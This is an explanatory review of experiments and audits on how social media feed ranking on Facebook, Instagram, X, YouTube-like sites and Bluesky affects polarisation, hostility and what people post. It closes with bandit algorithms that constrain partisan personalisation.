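Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the ranked one. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce both issue and affective polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

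People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet neither kind of polarisation changed significantly, nor did political knowledge. Some of these changes may have offset each other, since seeing fewer insults could reduce people's hostility while seeing more political posts increased it.

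In a second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers lowered the ranking of content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics for three months. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. Opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, filling less than half of the freed space, and sources in neither camp filled the rest. Treated users were also more likely to click or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

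None of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's ideology was, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero.

But the experiment removed very little political content. On a typical day, treated users saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. Political posts made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed, so if the 51 missing posts were typical, only three or four of them were political. The treatment also removed about one uncivil post a day. Users still had television, friends and the rest of the internet. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* points out that briefly changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect.

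The researchers reduced the number of like-minded posts people saw but, for ethical reasons, did not test an increase. They warn that an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the same project. The experiment cut users' exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. Attitudes and beliefs did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material. The average user had seen little of it before the experiment.

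### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used as their control, so it was not Facebook's usual feed. The changes were intended to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, and the published study did not mention them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the changes' effect and found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views. They argue that readers of the original study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

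A correction suggests that this conclusion might still be right. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. Reversing a 24% cut would raise that to 59 / 0.76, or about 78, still below 100. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on election day, almost six weeks into the experiment. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

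Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The criticism probably matters less for attitudes than for misinformation. If removing 70% of untrustworthy content left attitudes unchanged, a cut of about a quarter in the control group is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. Some doubt remains because the public does not know exactly what most of the 63 changes did, or when.

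### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the effects of more one-sided recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 people on a website they built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. The slanted recommender offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched, compared with two for the balanced recommender.

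The slanted recommender raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Opinions hardly moved, and the only significant shifts in policy attitudes were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in a conservative direction and both in the same minimum-wage experiment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and made some sequences increasingly extreme, but this had no substantial effect either.

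Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions, which averaged 23 minutes. In comparable experiments published in the same journal over the past decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds. But the two groups' viewing differed by much less than 23 minutes, and that difference is what matters. Over four choices, a difference of 12 percentage points is about half a video, and 6 points is about a quarter. At under five minutes a video, the slanted recommender replaced only one or two minutes of opposing material with supporting material.

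Liu and colleagues randomly assigned moderates a liberal or conservative opening video, which changed their attitudes more than the slanted recommender did. The videos could therefore persuade people, but the recommender did not change the mix of videos enough in one sitting to do the same. The researchers do not rule out effects from long-term use or on small groups of susceptible people.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

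The Meta experiments took a ranked feed away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's help to run the experiment. They paid participants in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed before it began.

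This created four groups. Two kept the feed they already had and two switched.

| Answers after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
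| Negative towards Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the policy and news questions 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) towards conservative views (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It also increased engagement by 0.14 s.d. Among people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off moved the index by 0.02 s.d., indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

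The first comparison includes only 1,206 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The asymmetry is harder to dismiss. If switching the algorithmic feed off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by 0.12. Judging by the published intervals and group sizes, if the two effects were symmetrical, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 200 experiments.

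The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Democrats made up 46% of participants, so if they did not move at all, everyone else must have moved about 0.22 s.d. to produce the average shift of 0.12 s.d. The gap between Democrats and everyone else would also have grown by about 0.22 s.d. In that case, the algorithm would have increased issue polarisation without increasing dislike of the other party.

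In 2023, X's ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists, and fewer from news organisations, than its chronological feed did. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks ranking by engagement could favour a different side in another country or on another platform.

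### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative political activists. Those who switched away from it did not significantly change whom they followed, so they kept getting posts from accounts they had found earlier.

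Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, including the one they were not using. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. So switching the algorithm off would not have restored the feed they had before.

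This is good evidence that the algorithm has a lasting effect on what people see. The evidence for a lasting effect on opinions is less direct, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The asymmetry comes from comparing different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry. But as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

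New follows probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 8.0% to 11.7%, while the share who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, which the 3.7-point rise wouldn't capture. But the algorithm was still on when participants answered the final survey, so the ranked feed may have influenced them directly.

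The X results change how to interpret the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Its participants had already used ranked feeds, as had the X users who switched the algorithm off, and neither group's attitudes changed. The Meta result therefore shows that removing the ranking for three months does not change opinions, but the ranking may have influenced them earlier. If much of the influence comes from the accounts people follow, leaving a platform should have a larger effect than changing the order of its posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

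The same explanation does not work for the experiment on like-minded sources. That treatment directly reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that people already followed, and attitudes still did not change. A better explanation is that it removed only a small number of political posts. Alternatively, people may keep their opinions after they stop seeing the posts that helped to form them.

### Hostile posts and dislike of the other party

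Affective polarisation did change when researchers altered how much hostile political content people saw. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. For the last seven days, a browser extension either moved hostile posts far down people's feeds or added more of them.

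Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Each confidence interval only just excludes zero, but two effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. Short surveys inside the feed also found less anger and sadness in the first group and more in the second. The survey after the experiment no longer detected these emotional differences.

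Piccardi and colleagues' treatment was much stronger than the one in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and about 10.6% of these, or roughly 17, were hostile before the treatment. Pushing hostile posts down the feed removed about 91% of them, or 15 a day, whereas the Facebook experiment removed about one uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people whose feeds contained almost no politics.

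The researchers compared altered versions of the ranked feed with the ordinary ranked feed, never with a chronological one, so their results do not show that X's algorithm makes people dislike the other party. They suspect that X already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But among political posts, hostile ones did not get more engagement than moderate ones.

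*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested altered feeds for longer, over six months around the 2024 election. In the study, 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, with designs such as favouring constructive posts or adding reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. A browser extension altered the feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones.

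| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Opinions on issues | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| *Like-minded sources* | Fewer posts from the user's own side | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Liu and colleagues | More videos from one side | One session | Little or no change | Little or no change |
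| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | 0.12 s.d. more conservative | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Not a main outcome | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Not a main outcome | 0.027 s.d. lower |

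Affective polarisation changed only in the two experiments that selected posts mainly for tone or quality. Selecting posts by political side or date did not affect it. How people's own side talks about opponents may therefore influence affective polarisation more than how many of that side's posts they read.

Findings also depend on which attitudes a study measures. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer to change. A study that measured only party loyalty would have missed the effects of X's algorithm.

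### From weeks to years

Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what a few years of exposure could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The answer depends on how quickly the shift fades. The table assumes that the algorithm pushes a user's opinions by the same amount every week and that a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades every week. Each row uses a different rate of fading, with the weekly push chosen to give a shift of 0.12 s.d. after seven weeks.

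| Share that fades each week | Weekly push (s.d.) | After 7 weeks | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.060 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A single measurement after seven weeks is consistent with all three rows, although they imply very different effects after three years. Results near zero are just as ambiguous. A shift of 0.02 s.d. every three months, too small for many trials to detect, would reach 0.8 s.d. in ten years if none of it faded, but would never exceed 0.04 s.d. if half the accumulated shift faded every three months.

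In the X experiment, people who had already used the ranked feed and kept it were no more conservative overall than people who had just switched to it for seven weeks. They were slightly more likely to choose Republican priorities (43.3% versus 42.5%) but less likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable (23.4% versus 25.2%). This suggests that the feed's effect levels off within weeks, since the established users should have been much more conservative if it had kept growing at its initial rate. However, the comparison is not random, because people had chosen their original feeds.

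There is also no sign that the effect on hostility grows steadily with longer exposure. Six months of altered feeds narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees, while one week with fewer hostile posts raised warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees. The two experiments altered feeds differently and measured slightly different things, so comparing them can't establish whether the effect grows over time.

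The result of switching the algorithm off does not fit any row of the table. The difference in conservatism between people who switched it off and people who kept it was close to zero. If the push had stopped when people switched off, they should have ended up 0.12 s.d. less conservative than those who kept the algorithm, whatever the rate of fading. With no fading, for example, those who kept it would have become another 0.12 s.d. more conservative, while those who switched off would not have changed.

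One possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues propose, is that followed accounts keep influencing users after the algorithm has introduced them. Another is that the first weeks produce a single, lasting change in opinion. In either case, a person's first exposure to the algorithm would matter more than the total time spent with it, and multiplying a weekly effect by the number of weeks would be misleading. Researchers could learn more by giving new users different feeds from their first day and surveying them for several years.

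### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of individuals whose friends mostly kept the normal ones. If people also influence each other, such trials can miss much of what an algorithm does to a whole platform. Suppose an algorithm moves each user's opinion by 0.02 s.d. directly, and each user also moves by half the average shift among the people they read. In a small trial, the people they read haven't shifted, so the measured effect is 0.02. If the platform changes everyone's feed, the total shift must satisfy

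shift = 0.02 + 0.5 × shift

which gives 0.04. If users instead moved by 0.8 of the average shift among the people they read, the total would be 0.10, or five times what the trial measured. If they reacted against those people, the effect on the whole platform would be smaller than in the trial. None of the experiments measured this influence.

Trials that assign individual users to different feeds also cannot detect whether an algorithm changes what people write. If a ranking system rewards angry posts, politicians and influencers may write more of them. The treatment and control groups' feeds both draw on the same supply of posts, so a trial would not count this as an effect of the algorithm. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that its rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would have different incentives.

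If an algorithm discourages moderates from posting, comparing the two groups in a trial would not reveal that effect either, because both groups use a platform where moderates post less.

People can also compensate for a change in one feed by using other platforms. Joshua Tucker, a co-author of the Meta studies, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people with the chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more. Some may have replaced one ranked feed with another, which would have weakened the treatment.

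Randomly assigning whole communities to different treatments would capture more of these effects, because members would read one another's changed posts. Oswald and colleagues did this with their six Reddit forums, but a reliable result would need many more forums.

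## Whose posts engagement ranking makes visible

Which political posts strangers see depends first on who chooses to write them, and moderates may prefer not to. The platform's ranking then determines how many people each post reaches.

In an invented example, 100 people are on the same side of an issue, 90 of them mild and 10 hostile. Each mild person posts once a week and each hostile person five times, so 50 of the week's 140 posts (36%) are hostile. If the ranking gives a hostile post 1.8 times as many views as a mild one, hostile posts get half of all views, although only one person in ten is hostile. Turning off the ranking would reduce the hostile posts' share of views only to 36%, because the hostile people would still post more.

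### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the second filter for 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each participant's ranked feed while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

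The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were for the ranked feed, in standard deviations (s.d.).

| What participants rated | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | not asked | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
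| Reader's opinion of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.75 s.d. in anger would move a political post from the median of the chronological feed to about the 77th percentile. The language model GPT-4 also rated the posts and gave similar results. The ranked feed made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey, which were anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

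The differences reflect everything the algorithm did, including adding posts from strangers, so they don't show how much of each difference came from reordering posts by accounts people already followed. The differences may also be smaller than the algorithm's total effect, because participants may have found some of the accounts they followed through the ranked feed. Participants reported their opinions of each side immediately after reading a post, so their answers are weak evidence of whether those opinions lasted.

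Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky with a similar result. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The researchers built the ranking themselves, so quirks of Twitter's code cannot explain the increase. Bluesky's users also lean left, which suggests that outrage can attract engagement even where users have few political opponents.

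### What people say they want to see

The ranked feed was slightly better than the chronological one at choosing posts that people wanted, but worse at choosing political posts that they wanted. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the roughly 20 posts that each participant had rated. A post scored 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, −1 if they did not, and 0 if they were indifferent. The third feed contained the ten posts with the highest scores, with ties broken at random.

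This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they affected participants' opinions of the two sides. A platform that gave people the political posts they asked for could therefore expose them less to the other side's views than one that maximised engagement.

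By contrast, earlier research on Facebook by Agan and others found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by considered choice, and not just by a reflex they would correct on reflection.

Their third feed could choose from only about 20 posts, around half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might welcome courteous posts from opponents if they saw more of them. In a further test, when a user would be equally happy to see several posts, the researchers favoured those without hostility. That version greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more from their own side. The danger of an echo chamber may therefore depend on how a platform chooses among the many posts a user would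 like equally.

### Replies to posts that people dislike

Twitter's ranking learned from users' behaviour, so something they did must have led it to show them political posts they didn't want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for that behaviour in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, which studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. The sample matched the population by ethnicity, gender and party.

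The researchers used a list of 19 basic values developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, caring and security. Participants filled in a survey about their own values. A browser extension collected each participant's "For You" feed and posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human ratings scored the values expressed in the posts. The researchers then estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in "For You". This comparison leaves out strangers' posts, which the 2023 audit included.

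The researchers measured how well the posts fitted a person by correlating two rankings of the 19 values. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
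| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What they believed X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

People followed, liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but replied to content that did not. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the finding, because the description might fit replies but does not fit likes or reposts.

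Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement, but in 2023 Twitter weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like. If every other action had the same weight as a like, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total. With the weights X published in August 2026, they would supply about 42%. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which a user replies to a post they object to, the ranking predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the user more of them, and the user replies again.

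The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had values data for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and 6.8% of 961 is about 65 replies. A correlation of −0.07 is also close to zero, so Democrats' replies look more unrelated to their values than opposed to them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the loop with an experiment.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since confirmed part of it. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier called the reply predictor the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). The company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. According to Bier, X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published weight for people who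 follow each other rose from 5 to 20, which adds 15 but only quadruples the weight. Bier's statement is good evidence that replies drove the problem, but the claim that X has largely fixed it still needs an outside audit.

### Why the mismatch was larger for Democrats

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats see many posts on X that conflict with their values, and that replying to these posts brings them more of the same. This may happen less to Republicans because the posts that attract the most engagement across X fit their values better. Epstein told 404 Media that the reason is still uncertain, and that Democrats and Republicans might also differ in how readily they react to such posts.

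The gap could also arise without any difference in how people reply. X was most likely to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring for others. The researchers appear to have compared every participant with the same list of promoted values. If so, an algorithm that treated all users identically would still match Republicans' values better, provided they care more about tradition and security. Researchers could test the loop better by estimating separately what X promotes to people who reply often and to people who seldom reply.

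A second, preregistered study again found a gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The finding that X's ranking fits Democrats' values poorly therefore seems reliable, but there is little evidence that the ranking conflicts with Republicans' values.

### How opponents' worst posts reach the feed

The example below uses X's published weights for likes (0.5), reposts (1) and replies (5). The probabilities are invented.

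| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable post from an ally | 6% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.050 |
| Provocative post from an opponent | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.079 |
| Courteous post from an opponent | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.021 |

Engagement ranking puts the provocative opponent first and the courteous one last. A feed can then become the unusual filter bubble described earlier, with plenty of posts from the other side but mostly from its most provocative members. Its reader could end up with a less accurate idea of opponents than someone who never saw their posts.

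Either of two small changes can move the ally's post above the provocative one, but neither helps the courteous opponent. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the reader marks the provocative post "not interested", its score falls to 0.035, below the ally's. If the reader and the ally follow each other, the higher weight on replies raises the ally's score to 0.080, just above the provocative post's.

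The audits support parts of this example. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's feed contained more posts from the other side, and more attacks on the reader's own side, than the feed based on stated preferences. The X study is less direct evidence, because a post can conflict with someone's values without coming from a political opponent, and its comparison included only posts from accounts that the participants followed.

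Hostility can also come from the reader's own side. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje and colleagues, 2021) covered 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news organisations. Mentioning the political out-group was associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as the increase associated with negative language. The association was stronger for politicians than for news organisations. People presumably share such posts mostly with others who agree. If so, a platform that gave less weight to replies and more to reposts might show users fewer provocations from opponents but more attacks on those opponents.

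When arguments between the two sides get the most replies, rewarding participation may mix the sides instead of sorting them. But people would then meet the opponents whose posts the system ranks highest, and could form beliefs about the other side that are as extreme as those held in Sarkar and Hadfield's ideological communities.

### How posters adapt

People who post can see what earns attention, and may change what they write. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that by rewarding some messages, ranking shows people what spreads and gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone. This could happen even if ranked feeds had little short-term effect on readers' beliefs.

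Törnberg (2026) argues in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?* that platforms have changed politics mainly by making politicians, journalists and movements compete for measured attention, which threats, enemies and broken taboos attract most efficiently. In the blog *Never Met a Science*, Munger describes the audience's feedback to producers as by far the largest effect of social media.

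The supply of posts can change in two ways. Posters may learn to write more provocatively, or provocative posters may stay while others give up. Suppose a forum has two angry posters and eight calm ones. If half the calm ones leave because nobody responds to them, the share of angry posters rises from 20% to 33% without anyone changing how they write.

There is some evidence for the second way on Reddit, where replies and upvotes seem to bring people back. But the studies by Das and Lavoie and by Oswald and colleagues concern where and how much people post, and neither shows that posters changed their tone to get a better response.

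According to Northwestern University, the engagement-ranked feed in the Bluesky experiment did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, although they saw much more outrage. This is evidence against simple imitation, at least over two months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards, because the researchers changed only what participants read. An angry post from someone with the engagement-ranked feed was no more likely to reach an audience than one from someone with the chronological feed.

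A better test would vary the feedback itself. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review one such change, which replaces feedback on whether others like a post with feedback on whether they trust it, and conclude that it reduces misinformation. That supports the idea that people respond to the kind of approval they can earn. But the change may not reduce hostility, because people might trust an angry post that is accurate.

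Hostile activity can increase without people changing. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which analyses a large experiment on an Indian platform, separates an engagement effect from an influence effect. If someone views 100 posts, shares 10% of them, and a fifth of those shares are toxic, they share two toxic posts. If a more engaging feed gets them to view 200 posts, they share four toxic ones with the same habits, which is the engagement effect. The influence effect is a rise in the toxic fraction of their shares. Both effects put more toxic posts into circulation, but only the influence effect is adaptation.

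The argument that people adapt their posts is probably strongest for politicians, influencers and news organisations, who depend on attention and watch their engagement figures closely. The typical Bluesky participant had much less to gain, so the lack of change there is only weak evidence against Clementson. But Rathje and colleagues' finding that attacks on opponents get extra shares does not prove that politicians attack more as a result. Even if they did, ranking would not be the only cause, since readers can reward attacks in a chronological feed too.

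If posters adapt to ranking, audits underestimate its effect. Suppose 10% of posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking. After posters adapt, 15% of all posts are hostile, and hostile posts make up 25% of the ranked feed. An audit comparing that feed with the current chronological feed would find a difference of 10 percentage points, although ranking raised the share from 10% to 25%, an increase of 15 points.

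### Whether readers allow for the distortion

In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, Lloyd (2026) reports that the psychologist Jay Van Bavel compares social media to a funhouse mirror, which gives a distorted reflection of society. Some of the distortion comes from who posts. According to Brady, a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. *Morality in the anthropocene* cites evidence that people are more outraged by immoral acts they learn about online than by those they witness in person, which suggests that the online examples are more extreme.

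Readers may know that platforms amplify hostile content. Milli and colleagues cite research by Rathje and others in which US adults said they believed this. But to correct for it, readers would also need to know how large the distortion is. In the example at the start, they see one hostile post for every mild one, while the group has one hostile person for every nine mild ones, so they would have to correct by a factor of nine. Someone who guessed a factor of three would still think that a quarter of the group was hostile.

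People on X seem to correct too little for the ranking. Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues correctly sensed that it fitted Democrats' values less well than Republicans', but both groups overestimated how well it fitted their own. Readers may also distort what they see. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Brady and others, which found that people perceive more outrage in online networks than there is, and that this inflates their beliefs about hostility between groups.

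The Bluesky experiment offers the most direct evidence because it compares the beliefs of people randomly assigned different feeds. Those with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. Many people in those networks would have been allies, so this doesn't show that participants also misjudged their opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Someone who makes that mistake may keep quiet about an insult that most other readers also dislike.

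## Ways to limit partisan sorting and silence

Sorting and silence arise at different steps of the argument, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, requiring a recommender to show everyone some posts from the other side would reduce sorting, but it would not give moderates who expect abuse any more reason to speak.

### Limiting what the bandit can choose

An ordinary bandit algorithm recommends the option with the best record more and more often. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, limit this by dividing content into groups, such as Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles, and setting a minimum and a maximum probability of showing each group in every round. If the maximum is 75% for each of two groups, at least a quarter of the articles a Republican sees will lean Democratic.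 The algorithm can still pick the Democratic-leaning articles that this reader is most likely to click.

Their faster algorithm is a version of ε-greedy that chooses among the permitted mixes of content and explores less over time.

The cost in revenue depends on how different the two sides' feeds are allowed to be. With the 75% maximum, Republicans can see Republican-leaning articles 75% of the time and Democrats 25% of the time, a difference of 0.5. In the researchers' experiments, lowering the maximum difference from 1 to 0.5 reduced revenue by roughly 2% for each 0.1, so the 75% maximum would reduce it by about 10%. *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), a later version, tested the method on liberal and conservative news articles and again found that it could control polarisation at some cost to revenue.

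However, someone has to choose the limits. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) point out that it is hard to say how the minimum for fashion should compare with that for world events, and that a fixed minimum can force people to see material that interests nobody. They wanted a rule that adjusts to what users like.

Their first attempt required each user's mix of content to stay within a fixed distance of the average mix. This put the whole burden on the minority. When most users are on one side, the average is already close to what the majority wants, so the platform can satisfy the rule by changing only the minority's feeds. Their preferred rule instead sets a minimum for every user and every category:

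user's probability of seeing a category ≥ γ × average probability across all users

If γ is 0, the platform can personalise without limit. If γ is 1, everyone must get the same mix.

Suppose half the users respond only to left-wing content and half only to right-wing content. By symmetry, the average user sees 50% left-wing and 50% right-wing content. With γ = 0.5, every user must see at least 0.5 × 50% = 25% of each type. The platform then earns most by showing each user 75% content from their own side and 25% from the other.

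The table shows how much own-side content each group gets when the sides are unequal, with a maximum distance of 0.3 for the first rule and γ = 0.5 for the second.

| Split between the sides | Distance rule: majority | Distance rule: minority | γ rule: majority | γ rule: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 80–20 | 100% | 38% | 90% | 60% |

The minority still gives up more under the γ rule, but the majority now contributes.

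A high γ can be worse than a moderate one. The rule sets no minimum for a category that nobody sees, so a platform can comply by dropping the minority's content. With an 80–20 split, doing so becomes the most profitable choice once γ is above 0.625. It is never the most profitable choice when γ is 0.5 or less, the range Borgs and colleagues recommend.

### What the limits cost

Borgs and colleagues learn users' preferences under the γ rule by running a copy of UCB for each user and coordinating the copies so that their combined choices satisfy the rule. Total regret for n users, k categories and T rounds grows at most in proportion to n√(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that with two categories, more than 100 users and γ of at most 0.5, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below n√T/900, so their algorithm is close to the best possible.

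The bound for UCB1 grew with the logarithm of T, but it applied to a known gap between the arms. This bound also covers gaps too small to detect in T rounds. It still only doubles when the number of rounds quadruples, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero.

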